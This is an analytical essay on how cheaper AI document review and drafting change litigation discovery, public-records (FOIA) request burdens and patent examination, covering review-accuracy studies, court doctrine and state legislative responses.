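Suppose a company has to review one million documents and people do the work for $1 per document. The review costs $1 million, and a judge might well call that an undue burden. If AI does it for 5 cents per document, the review costs $50,000 and the objection is much weaker. But AI also lets the other side ask for more, because it helps them write detailed requests, notice gaps in what they have received and read whatever arrives. Having to read it all used to be the main limit on how much they requested. If the request grows to 20 million documents, the review costs $1 million again.

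Whether requests grow that much depends on how quickly the value of additional documents declines. Suppose the parties review the most valuable documents first, and the judge allows discovery until the next document is worth no more to the case than it costs to review. If the nth document is worth (1,000,000 / n)^b dollars, where a higher b means that value declines faster, and each document costs p dollars to review, the parties stop at 1,000,000 / p^(1/b) documents. At $1 each, they stop at one million.

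| b | Loss of value each time n doubles | Documents reviewed at 5 cents | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 400 million | $20 million |
| 1 | 50% | 20 million | $1 million |
| 2 | 75% | about 4.5 million | about $224,000 |

The bill returns to $1 million only in the middle row. The last row is probably closer to most lawsuits, because a few people usually wrote most of the important messages and modern search tools rank their documents near the top. The first row is unrealistic for nearly every company, if only because so few have 400 million documents to search.

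The calculation leaves out requesting parties that want documents mainly because they are expensive for the opponent to produce. A judge cannot easily tell this motive from real interest in the evidence. The calculation also measures only the final bill, but a party that receives 20 times as many documents for the same money may find proof it would otherwise have missed.

### Do savings disappear in an arms race?

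*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that adversarial work will use up most of the savings from AI unless courts and regulators change the rules. Clients pay for outcomes, such as a good settlement, and the outcome depends on how their lawyers' work compares with the other side's. If both sides become twice as productive, each must do twice as much work to keep up, and neither gains an advantage. Lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to resist the extra work.

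Their main evidence is what happened when offices replaced paper with digital files. Searchable text could have made discovery cheaper, but the number of documents grew sharply, and lawyers used the extra volume to raise their opponents' costs. Large companies reported that their average annual spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

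Curl and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't prove that digital files caused the increase. The sources also weren't disinterested, since companies and defense lawyers had long complained about discovery. And the spending covers much more than discovery.

The best reply comes from Engstrom and Gelbach and is mostly about timing. Digital documents multiplied before there were good tools for reviewing them. The spending figures end in 2008, four years before a federal court first approved review by machine learning in a published decision, so they cover a period when lawyers had far more documents but still reviewed them largely by hand. Engstrom and Gelbach expect the cost of review to fall faster from now on than the volume of documents grows. Much of discovery concerns messages, and people can write and read only so many. One 2015 industry report forecast that the average business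 user's email would grow from 122 messages a day to just 126 by 2019.

That ceiling is less secure now that AI drafts emails and transcribes meetings that used to go unrecorded. Engstrom and Gelbach also concede that total costs may not fall if judges respond to cheaper review by approving larger requests. Curl and colleagues make the same point, so the two sides disagree more about whether judges will stop the arms race than about how it works.

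Judges can stop an arms race in discovery because the proportionality rule lets them refuse a request that costs more than it is worth. They have less control over how many experts a party hires or how many hours it spends on a brief, so the arms race argument seems stronger there. It is also stronger when the two sides are well matched. In *Force Multiplier?*, Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones worry more about cases in which only one side uses AI well and gains leverage over the other.

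Some of the growth in requests would be desirable. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng) describes how companies keep evidence about their automated systems out of court. They argue that the other side hasn't shown why it needs the evidence, which is often impossible to show without seeing the evidence first. They also rely on limits such as trade secrecy and the cost of production. Proportionality can protect a poor litigant from being outspent, but it can also give a rich defendant an excuse to withhold documents. Cheaper review makes that excuse less believable, but it doesn't affect trade secrecy claims.

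### How well AI review works

Recall and precision measure the accuracy of a document review. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are responsive. A review that selects every document has perfect recall but very low precision.

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*, 2026) reports a test of Relativity's aiR for Review, a generative AI tool. The researchers work at Redgrave LLP, a law firm that specializes in electronic discovery. They took 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files from a matter in which a client had answered a regulator's subpoena. They wrote instructions for the tool and corrected them twice after trial runs on 50 documents. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the 1,600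 documents between them and decided which were responsive.

The lawyers found 559 responsive documents. The tool selected 554, of which 469 were correct, so recall was 83.9% and precision 84.7%. Lawyers commonly accept a recall of 70% to 75% from older software. Counting the tool's "borderline" documents as selected raised recall to 96.2% but lowered precision to 58.4%. The run took about 35 minutes, while one person reviewing a document a minute would have needed nearly 27 hours.

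The tool did worse when the answer was not in the text. One topic in the subpoena covered only 2023, and because the tool could not use the files' dates, its precision on that topic was 18.2%. It could not tell whether someone had ticked a box on a checklist. The team also gave up on a set of industry workpapers full of templates and links. The tool ran on a model from May 2024, which was long out of date by late 2026, so its reading has probably improved. A better model alone would not fix the missing dates and attachments, because they are limits of the product around the model.

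Precision also depends on the share of documents that are responsive. In this sample the share was 35%, which is unusually high. With the same error rates, precision would fall from 84.7% to about 45% in a collection where 7.3% of documents were responsive.

Redgrave LLP ran its second and larger test on 45,004 public documents about the opioid industry, a collection it chose because it was difficult. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on compliance with the law, so a mention of opioids or sales was not enough. By the firm's estimate, the AI tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents, while a conventional review with older machine learning and contract lawyers found 64.4%.

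Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and found that the comparison was unfair. Contract lawyers made the final decision on every document in the conventional review but did not screen the AI tool's selections. They rejected 34% of the documents that the firm's expert considered responsive, so no process that relied on their decisions could have found more than about 66% of those documents.

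| Who has the last word | Recall, older machine learning | Recall, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 64% | 59.5% |
| The software | 97.2% | 88% |

The older system's 97.2% came from a procedure that would probably have cost too much to be proportionate. But another older method, trained on only 2,000 human decisions, roughly matched the generative tool and took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware once the documents were ready. Cormack and Grossman helped develop the older methods, so they are not neutral. The test also covered only one case, and the expert's sample contained just 73 responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman's criticism of the original comparison is still convincing.

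Accurate, cheap review may have been available for about ten years, in which case much of the saving should already have happened. In a 2014 Tax Court case that Engstrom and Gelbach mention, an expert testified that machine learning would cut the cost of a review from $500,000 to $80,000. Generative AI may matter more in smaller cases. The older methods need people to label many examples first, which isn't worthwhile for a few thousand documents, while a generative tool works from written instructions.

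Neither test includes a price per document. When Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity how much review its subscription includes and what it charges beyond that, the company declined to give figures. The 5 cents in the example is therefore an assumption, and it excludes the cost of having people check the results. In the opioid test, the tool's recall and precision imply that it selected about 22% of the documents. If lawyers checked each of those for $1, mostly to avoid disclosing privileged material, a review of one million documents would cost about $274,000, including $50,000 for AI. If the request grew to only about 3.65 million documents, the bill would be back at $1 million.

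In-house legal departments were not yet seeing lower costs from their outside law firms, according to a 2025 survey of 657 in-house lawyers cited by Keeling and colleagues, though 52% of the lawyers said they already used generative AI.

### The last adjustment: email and backup tapes

Courts have already adjusted discovery once to a sudden change in its cost. Laura Zubulake, who had worked for the bank UBS, sued it for sex discrimination and asked for emails that survived only on backup tapes. In 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin had UBS restore five tapes as a sample, to learn what they contained and what the work cost. Restoring and searching the rest would cost about $166,000, and Scheindlin ordered Zubulake to pay a quarter of that. UBS had to pay the remainder and the full cost of having lawyers review the emails, which Scheindlin put at about $108,000. She thought the responding party should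 always pay for review once the data is readable, and AI now reduces the cost of that review.

National rule-makers followed three years later with the 2006 amendments, which formally covered electronically stored information and added the limit on data that is not reasonably accessible. Artigliere and colleagues see this as the usual order, in which judges improvise first and rule-makers amend the rules later. Proportionality had been in the rules since 1983, but in 2015 rule-makers moved it into the definition of what a party may discover. By most accounts judges then applied it more strictly, although the wording had changed little.

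The Supreme Court made a much blunter adjustment in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone customers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete. The Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, partly to spare defendants the "potentially enormous expense of discovery" in cases with little factual support. Two years later it confirmed that the test covers all federal civil suits. A self-represented plaintiff whose case involves 200 pages of records must therefore pass a test that the Court justified partly by the cost of huge antitrust cases. The test is hardest on plaintiffs who need discovery to learn the facts, because they must state those facts before discovery begins.

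Engstrom and Gelbach expect cheaper review to undermine this reasoning. Under Kerr's theory, judges should then relax the plausibility test, just as they tightened it when discovery seemed too expensive. They are unlikely to do so soon, because federal courts already have far more pro se cases than before ChatGPT, and an easier test would let more of them continue. The chance that the Supreme Court relaxes the test by the end of 2028 is probably below 5%.

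### The next adjustment

Judges have already begun to consider the price of machine review when they assess the burden of discovery. In 2012 a federal magistrate judge in New York approved the use of machine learning in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. A year later, in *Chevron v. Donziger*, another judge in the same court rejected a complaint about burdensome discovery, observing that such software could do the work at a "fraction of the cost." Neither decision required a change in the rules. There is about a 90% chance that by the end of 2028 several federal judges will have rejected burden objections because generative AI makes review cheap.

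Courts generally let the responding party choose how to review its documents, so a judge would use the price of AI review to measure the burden without ordering anyone to use AI. A company that prefers human reviewers could still hire them at its own expense. The AI price will be hard to find because vendors don't publish it. Judges can ask each side for written quotes, and should expect one price for running the software on every document and another for having people check the documents it selects. A company will exaggerate the burden if it quotes only the price of human review, and a requesting party will understate it if it leaves out the human checking.

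Cost shifting could deal with very large requests. Since 2015, Rule 26 has expressly allowed judges to divide the expense of discovery when they issue protective orders. A judge could have the responding company pay for the first million documents and the requesting party pay for the rest. At 5 cents each, an extra million documents would cost the requesting party $50,000, and an extra 19 million would cost $950,000. A party that only wanted to run up its opponent's bill would have no reason to request more than the first million. This would work between two large companies, but an employee suing an employer could rarely afford even the first $50,000. Such orders have perhaps a one in three chance of becoming common in large commercial cases by the end of 2028, and a much lower chance in suits by individuals.

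Numerical caps are easier to apply. The federal rules already limit each side to 25 written questions and ten depositions (interviews under oath) unless the judge or the other side agrees to more. They set no such limit on requests for documents, and one would achieve little, because a single request can cover 20 million files. Limiting the number of custodians, the people whose files a party must search, is more effective. In 2011 an advisory council to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, proposed a limit of five custodians for each side and five search terms for each custodian. The limit on search terms loses its purpose when AI reads every document, but the limit on custodians still works. More judges will probably (about 65%) impose limits of this kind. A national cap on the number of documents is very unlikely before 2029, because changes to the federal rules take years.

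Parties will almost certainly argue more often over whether an AI review was good enough. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that courts accepted older review software because it sorts a fixed set of documents, people can check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. The paper finds these three features missing from generative AI in general, but a generative tool that labels each document as responsive or not has all of them. Judges should be more cautious about accepting an AI summary in place of the documents, because a summary does not have all three.

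*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the tool on a random sample of about 1,000 documents before the full run, and usually checking again at the end. A sample of that size gives an imprecise estimate of recall when responsive documents are rare. The 73 responsive documents in the opioid sample left a margin of error of about eight percentage points on either side of the AI tool's estimated recall. If only 1% of documents were responsive, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and if the tool found eight of them, that would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Larger requests tend to bring in documents that are less likely to be responsive, so the tool's recall on them will also be harder to check.

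The parties may disagree about which documents are responsive. In the opioid test, the expert and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that at least one of them called responsive. The two sides' reviewers could therefore honestly reach different recall figures for the same production.

Requesting parties will also want to see the instructions that the lawyers gave the AI. With older software, some judges required a party to reveal the examples it used for training, while others only encouraged it. Instructions deserve more protection than examples because they set out in plain language what the lawyers consider important. Judges will probably require parties to disclose accuracy figures more often than instructions.

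Keeling and colleagues warn that negotiations over these matters could, for now, make AI review more expensive than the older methods. Curl and colleagues suggest that judges appoint special masters, neutral outsiders who manage discovery, but they also charge fees. If AI would save $40,000 in a case, a few weeks of motions about the instructions could easily cost more. In smaller cases, the parties would often do better to agree on a sample size and an acceptable recall before the review starts.

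## Public records requests

A company that receives an excessive demand for documents in a lawsuit can ask the judge to narrow it, but a federal agency usually has nobody to ask when it receives an excessive FOIA request. Requesters don't have to give a reason, so the agency can't refuse on the ground that the records are worth less than the work of finding them, as a judge can under the proportionality rule. The agency has 20 working days to decide what to release, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and it bears almost all of the cost. Federal agencies spent $661 million on FOIA in fiscal 2025 and collected $2.5 million in fees, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). That is roughly $400 for each request processed, of which requesters paid about $1.54 on average.

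### The limits FOIA does have

An agency may reject a request that doesn't reasonably describe the records, which means that an employee who knows the subject couldn't find them with reasonable effort. Agencies closed only 1.21% of requests for this reason in fiscal 2025. The rule prevents requests for everything about a vague topic, but a clear request can still cover a million emails.

Agencies may be relying on the requirement that a request "reasonably describes" the records sought more than the figure suggests. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) describes 26 occasions in 2024 and 2025 when agencies told the Archive, a research group that files many requests, to clarify or narrow one. In 18 of them, the agency threatened to close the request if the Archive missed a deadline. The Department of Energy wrote that it would treat silence as voluntary withdrawal. Blutstein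 (2026) reports in *FOIA News* that 1,508 of the 3,916 requests the Department of Education processed in fiscal 2025 ended in withdrawal. That is 39%, compared with less than 2% across the government. Some of those requesters may simply have lost interest, but using the requirement this way is the kind of adjustment Kerr's theory would predict, since agencies can't change their own deadlines for responding but are the first to interpret "reasonably describes."

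Fees depend on who is asking. Commercial requesters pay for search, review and copying. Journalists, schools and noncommercial scientific institutions pay only for copying beyond the first 100 pages, and everyone else also pays for search after the first two hours. Agencies closed 0.46% of requests for fee-related reasons. An agency that misses its deadline generally can't charge for the search, so fees do less to limit requests when agencies have a backlog.

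A federal appeals court added a further limit in 1976. In *Open America v. Watergate Special Prosecution Force*, which involved an FBI backlog, it held that judges could give an agency more time if the agency showed that it faced far more requests than Congress had anticipated, lacked the staff to answer them on time and was working through them diligently. The court used Congress's 1974 expectations as its baseline, so the case is an early equilibrium adjustment for records requests. Twenty years later Congress narrowed the rule. A predictable workload now excuses delay only if the agency is making reasonable progress on its backlog, and the federal backlog grew by 27% in fiscal 2025. An agency could argue that nobody predicted AI-written requests, but that argument becomes less plausible each year.

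The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act also lets anyone request information without giving a reason and sets a deadline of 20 working days. A central government department may refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, and the limit for most other public bodies is £450. Staff time is counted at £25 an hour, so the limits equal 24 and 18 hours of work. An office can add together the costs of similar requests that one person makes within 60 working days. It can also refuse a vexatious request, after considering the burden, the motive and the value of the information. The US FOIA has no equivalent of either rule.

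### How much of the increase comes from AI

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, a record and more than twice the number ten years earlier. AI probably explains little of that growth. Requests rose by 29% in fiscal 2023, 25% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, so the fastest growth came when the fewest people were using chatbots. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of the requests and accounted for more than half of the latest increase. Many of its requesters want their own immigration files, and they have had reasons unrelated to AI to ask for them. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* reports that a Justice Department official called the 2024 increase "unprecedented" but couldn't comment on its causes.

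Staff cuts explain more of the federal backlog than AI does. The number of full-time FOIA staff fell from 5,628 in 2024 to 4,823 in 2025, while the number of requests processed per employee rose from 266 to 339. At that higher rate, the 2024 staff would have processed 1.9 million requests in 2025, about 200,000 more than agencies received. The real figure would have been lower if the remaining staff raised their rate by doing the easy requests first, but AI still seems unlikely to account for most of the delay.

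The text of the requests is better evidence. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, estimated that AI wrote some or all of at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026, compared with almost none before 2025. MIT Technology Review published the estimate on November 25, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The department's log for May held 194 requests, according to Law Street Media's *FOIA Requests Probe Education Department Dismantling*, so if July was similar, 29% would be fewer than 60 requests. Adam Marshall notes in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the department also lost 54% of its FOIA staff in fiscal 2025, and that a simple request there took 171 days on average.

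A survey of 193 current and recent federal FOIA staff in early 2026 suggests that AI's share was smaller elsewhere. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) reports that 46% said they had received AI-generated requests, 4% said they had not and half didn't know. Of those who had, 58% put the share at a tenth of requests or less. They recognized AI by odd or overly formal wording, by legal citations that were almost right, and by timing, such as 100 requests arriving within seconds. Timing is a poor clue because, as the committee points out, ordinary scripts have been sending requests in bulk for years. Staff would also miss any AI-written request that was short and sensible.

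### Bulk senders and individuals

Two groups are sending more requests. One is data companies whose customers want government contracts. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send roughly 180,000 requests a year, and NationGraph claims to send about 10,000 a day, according to MIT Technology Review's figures in Newsroom America. If it sends them only on working days, NationGraph's total would be about 2.5 million a year, more than the whole federal government receives.

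The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so 180,000 requests is an average of two each. The clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, used to get a request from SmartProcure about once a year. The clerk now gets one every quarter, and other companies write monthly or more often. Panton's trouble is that a dozen companies can each write to every town in the country. No single request is abusive, and a limit on the number of requests one sender may make to one office would not affect these companies.

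Individuals with chatbots concentrate on one office. They may send long requests, reply at length to any question about them, and then appeal. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records expected about 6,000 appeals in 2026, twice as many as in 2021. Appeals to federal agencies rose by 59% in fiscal 2025, four times as fast as requests. AI could well have contributed, since an appeal is a legal argument and used to need more skill than a request. But two-thirds of the federal appeals went to Homeland Security, so a change in how that department answers requests could explain much of the rise.

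Political groups that send requests in bulk are hard to classify. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) describes automated requests to federal agencies, paid for with right-wing money. Such groups aren't commercial, and they can claim with some justification to be monitoring the government, which is the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act.

### Britain relies on the existing rules

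Officials told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK Act outside Scotland, that AI-assisted requests were longer, broader and harder to understand. The ICO's guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), advises them that existing principles are generally adequate for such requests. A request written by AI is still valid, even if it cites a case that doesn't exist. Officials may tell the requester about the mistake, ask for clarification and help to narrow the request. If it is still too large, they can refuse it under the cost limit. They can also refuse a stream of near-identical requests or a coordinated campaign as vexatious.

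This is sensible advice for dealing with an individual whose chatbot-written request is too broad. Often that person wants one document, and a short conversation will save both sides work. US staff surveyed by the FOIA Advisory Committee also found that talking to requesters was the most successful way to handle difficult requests. The advice is less useful against a company that sends a modest, clear request to every council in England, because each council has to judge only the request it received and would find nothing wrong with it.

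### California's two laws

California considered much stronger measures but dropped most of them. CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026) contains the successive versions of a bill by Assemblymember Blanca Pacheco. An early version would have charged people for staff time once a request took more than two hours of searching, or once their requests took more than ten hours in a month, but would have exempted journalists and researchers. Pacheco removed the fees after protests, and the Assembly passed a bill that only lengthened deadlines. She then added new fees (Wolffe, *California lawmaker rolls back new public records barriers after fierce opposition*, 2026).

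Under the June 10 version, commercial requesters, including those who want records to train AI, would have paid $22 to $66 an hour, according to a fuller copy of Wolffe's story in Lassen News. Agencies can normally charge only for copies. An agency could also have asked a court to find that a requester had acted with malicious intent, and it would not have had to answer the request while the case was pending.

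Hourly fees would have made bulk requests expensive. If every office in the country charged them and each request took three hours, about the average in Montpelier, a company that sends 180,000 requests a year would owe $12 million to $36 million. Pursuit has raised $25.5 million from investors in total. Exporting a list of purchase orders may take only half an hour, but the bill would still be $2 million to $6 million, and the company would choose more carefully which towns to ask.

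One opponent called the bill a "virtual horror show of governmental non-transparency" in LAist's *This lawmaker's proposal could make California 'the most secretive state'* (2026). The provision on malicious intent deserved much of this criticism, because it would have let officials take their critics to court and stop answering their requests while the case was pending. The resident who files 70% of Montpelier's requests may be a nuisance or may be the only person in town checking the city's accounts, and city officials are poorly suited to judge which. The commercial fee was easier to defend because federal law already has one, though someone would still have had to decide which requesters count as commercial.

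Pacheco removed all of this on June 25. The law enacted on September 30 changes the deadline for an agency's first response from ten days to ten business days, and the possible extension from 14 days to 14 business days. The longest wait for that response rises from about three and a half weeks to nearly five. The First Amendment Coalition's *FAC opposes AB 1821* (2026) objects that the response doesn't include the records, only a decision on whether the agency has them and will release them. The law gives agencies slightly more time but doesn't reduce their work.

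SB 1159 excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" under the California Public Records Act and several other laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). AB 1821, a separate law, does not address AI systems as requesters. The governor's office handled both bills the same way on the same day. No legislator voted against SB 1159 on the floor of either house.

SB 1159 will probably affect very few records requests. A corporation is still a person under the Act, so NationGraph can keep sending requests in its own name. Individuals can presumably keep using chatbots too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) proposed an amendment to protect people who use AI for their own requests, and the Assembly amended the bill two days after the committee approved it. The remaining case is software that sends requests with no person or company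 behind it. Schmitz and colleagues had found no evidence of such requests yet, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. The June version let agencies use the detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide, but those tools cover images, audio and video, not text such as a records request.

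### Indiana and Australia

Indiana went further than California. Its agencies may now charge people from other states, answer residents first and deny requests they suspect are for data scraping, according to Newsroom America. Adams County has banned all commercial use of its records.

The preference for residents should survive a challenge. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Virginia law that gives only Virginians a right to the state's records. One challenger, a Californian, collected property records for paying clients, much as the new companies do. Residency is easy to check, but a company can get around the preference by hiring one person in Indianapolis, which is harder for a Chicago reporter with a single question about an Indiana prison. Letting offices deny requests they suspect are automated is more troubling, because a busy office can decide that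 an awkward request looks automated.

Australia's government has considered bringing back application fees for federal records requests after officials pointed to a wave of AI-generated ones, Local Government Lawyer reports. The country abolished its A$30 fee in 2010. At that price, 180,000 requests would cost A$5.4 million, so a flat fee restrains bulk senders. It also deters ordinary people, as court fees do. After Ireland introduced a €15 fee in 2003, requests fell by more than half within a year, according to its Information Commissioner. The Irish government abolished the fee in 2014.

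The table compares these measures for two requesters: a company that writes once to each of thousands of offices, and a resident who uses a chatbot to write to one office dozens of times.

| Measure | Company writing to every office | Resident writing often to one office |
|---|---|---|
| UK cost limit and vexatious rule | Little effect, since each request is modest | Strong effect on huge or repetitive requests |
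| California's business-day deadlines | Waits slightly longer | Waits slightly longer |
| California's exclusion of AI systems | None while a company is the requester | Probably none |
| Hourly fee for commercial use (dropped in California) | Strong | None, unless the office misclassifies the request |
| Indiana's limits on outsiders | Strong, until it hires a resident | Little, unless the office suspects scraping |
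| Flat application fee | Moderate, and rises with every request | Moderate, and worst for people with little money |
| Publishing records in advance | Removes the need for many requests | Little |

More states will probably follow Indiana's approach than Britain's. There is about an 80% chance that at least three more states will enact limits or charges for commercial, out-of-state or automated requests by the end of 2028, because the burden falls on companies that can't vote there. There is less than a 5% chance that Congress will cap the number of federal requests a person can make.

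### Publishing records before anyone asks

Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of their costs from commercial requesters. She recommends that agencies publish commonly requested records in advance. Federal agencies already have to post records that people have requested three times or more, and the National Archives' *2024-2026 FOIA Advisory Committee Approves Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) includes a proposal that Congress expand such duties. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* praises the State Department's policy of "release to one, release to all", which makes records released to one person available to everyone.

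This suits purchase orders very well because the companies all want the same data in the same form. A town that posted its purchase orders every month could answer each company with a link. It's the only measure in the table that reduces the office's work without reducing anyone's access. A small town may need the state's help to set it up, since someone must still remove bank details and similar information from each batch before it goes online.

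Publishing records before anyone requests them doesn't help with the largest group of federal requests, which are for immigration files, because Homeland Security can't make those files public. Secure accounts where people can download their own files would help more. Advance publication also doesn't help much with emails, which FOIA staff in the survey said are the hardest records to process. An office can't predict which emails someone will want, and reviewing all of them in advance would take too much work.

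### AI and the plea of burden

So far, most of the pressure has been on the agencies. As they acquire AI tools, their excuses for refusing or delaying requests will also become harder to defend.

Redaction takes up much of the work of answering records requests. Of the federal requests that agencies decided on the merits in fiscal 2025, 75% ended in a partial release, so someone had to review the documents and remove material. Homeland Security already uses AI to help with redaction. Suppose an agency tells a court that reviewing 100,000 emails at one minute each would take 1,667 hours. If software can reliably pick out the 10% that contain anything sensitive, and people check only those, the work falls to 167 hours, and the judge has much less reason to excuse the agency or give it years to finish.

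Judges should apply this reasoning more cautiously than they would in discovery, because towns have limited budgets and many offices don't have the software. One FOIA officer wrote in the survey that "just because it exists doesn't mean we have it". Mistakes can also harm third parties, such as a witness whose home address the software fails to redact. Marshall notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the Justice Department still hasn't issued the guidance on AI in FOIA work that an advisory subcommittee requested in 2024.

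AI search could make the UK cost limit produce a perverse result, because the limit counts the time an office spends finding information but not the time it spends redacting it. Suppose a council officer can locate 100 relevant emails an hour. A request for 2,700 of them would take 27 hours, and the council could refuse it under the 18-hour limit. If AI finds them all in two hours, the limit no longer applies. The officer still has to read every email for private information, which takes 90 hours at two minutes each. The council could then refuse only by calling the request vexatious because of the burden, even if the requester was polite and had a good reason. Parliament or ministers could fix this by counting redaction time, and AI search greatly strengthens the case for that change.

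### Practical obscurity

AI also affects what agencies may withhold. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists had requested the FBI's criminal history record on a businessman whose family company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the information in such a record comes from courts and police stations that are open to the public, but the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold it because releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The Court saw a great difference between a computerized summary in one place and papers scattered across the country, which only a diligent searcher would find and whose "practical obscurity" was worth protecting.

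The courthouse files were public, but the work of visiting every courthouse kept the businessman's record obscure. An AI agent that can search thousands of court websites, match names and write a summary removes much of that work, at least for records that are online.

AI can combine scattered records, so a journalist can argue that the FBI has nothing left to protect by withholding a compiled record that anyone could now put together. An agency can respond that the same ability makes every release more dangerous. For example, a file with the names blacked out may still give a date, a job title and a town, which may be enough to identify someone when combined with other records.

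Kerr's theory favors the agency here, since a judge who wants to keep privacy at its old level will let it withhold more as assembling records gets easier. The Justices reasoned similarly about location data in *Jones* and *Carpenter*, and the Sixth Circuit has already done so under FOIA. In 1996 it ordered the release of mug shots of people awaiting trial, but in *Detroit Free Press v. Department of Justice* (2016) it overruled itself by nine votes to seven, largely because the internet had made those photographs permanent and easy to find. There is perhaps a 65% chance that by the end of 2028 a federal appeals court will cite AI's ability to link records as a reason for withholding some, and about a 15% chance that one will order a release because AI has already ended the records' obscurity.

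Giving more weight to the risk that AI could identify people in released records would protect privacy but reduce public access, and it could affect many requests. The two privacy exemptions already made up 61% of all the exemptions agencies cited in fiscal 2025. If the mere possibility that AI could identify someone were enough to justify withholding a file, agencies could withhold almost any file about people.

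Judges could ask an agency for evidence that people in a redacted file can still be identified. Since 2016 an agency that wants to withhold a record has generally had to show that it can reasonably foresee harm from releasing it. The agency could give the redacted file to a capable AI model, in a secure system with access to public records, and count how many of the people the model correctly identifies. The agency would have a good argument for further redactions if the model identified 40 of 100 people, and the judge would have a good reason to order the release if it identified none.

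## Patent examination

Federal agencies recover almost none of what they spend on FOIA, but the US Patent and Trademark Office pays for all its work with fees. Its former director says it costs the taxpayer nothing (Kappos 2026, *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos*). More applications therefore bring in more money to hire examiners, so the office seems much better able to handle a surge than a county with one lawyer for its records requests. But new examiners need long training, and the office can get through extra applications more quickly by spending less time on each.

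A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. In exchange, the inventor must explain publicly how to make and use it. The application ends with claims, numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. An examiner searches the prior art and rejects any claim that is not new or would have been obvious. The patent office must grant a patent unless it can show a reason to refuse, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding disqualifying prior art will normally approve the application.

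Representative Darrell Issa, who chairs the House subcommittee on patents, said at a March 2026 hearing that an examiner has 17 or 18 hours for each application (transcribed in Crouch 2026, *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). In that time, the examiner must understand the invention, search the world's publications and answer the applicant's arguments.

### A backlog older than AI drafting

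The USPTO received 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before, according to its current director's *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026). The backlog of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to the USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). By August 2026 it had fallen to about 756,000, which is still 19 months' worth of filings.

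Applicants waited an average of 20.8 months for a first response in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, by Kappos's figures. A final decision took 27.9 months on average in February, according to Squires. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the wait for a final decision had grown by 11% since January 2025, which would put it at about 29 months. This wait has lengthened while the backlog has shrunk, partly because the patent office told examiners to take the oldest cases first, and each old case raises the average when it ends.

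Little of this looks like the work of AI. Filings grew by almost 4% a year in the period to 2016, according to Kappos, so 2% is not a surge. The loss of examiners better explains recent trouble, since the share who leave each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) describes how patents about generative AI have multiplied, but the increase doesn't show whether people or AI wrote them. Any effect of AI drafting will also be slow to appear, because the office normally keeps applications secret for 18 months. In December 2026, researchers could not yet read most applications first filed after mid-2025.

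### Cheaper drafting

Lawyers and technical experts may spend 30 to 40 hours on a patent application, at a cost of $5,000 to $15,000, according to a 2022 estimate in *PatentScore* (2025). AI can do a growing part of this work. *LogicTree-RAG* (2026), for example, describes a system that organizes technical material into a full-length draft.

Suppose AI reduces the cost of drafting a patent application from $10,000 to $3,000. The basic fees for filing, search and examination have been $2,000 since January 2025, so the total falls from $12,000 to $5,000. A patent worth $8,000 on average, after allowing for the chance of refusal, becomes worth seeking. The applicant still needs an invention, and large companies probably already file on their most valuable ones, so many of the additional applications will cover small variations. These take an examiner just as long to search.

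Issa is more worried about length, warning that AI could turn an application with ten claims into one with thousands. An examiner with 18 hours has nearly two hours for each of ten claims, but 65 seconds for each of 1,000. The office allows some extra time for unusually large applications, but *GAO report confirms systemic patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025), a post on the advocacy site Patent Progress, reports that examiners find it hard to get.

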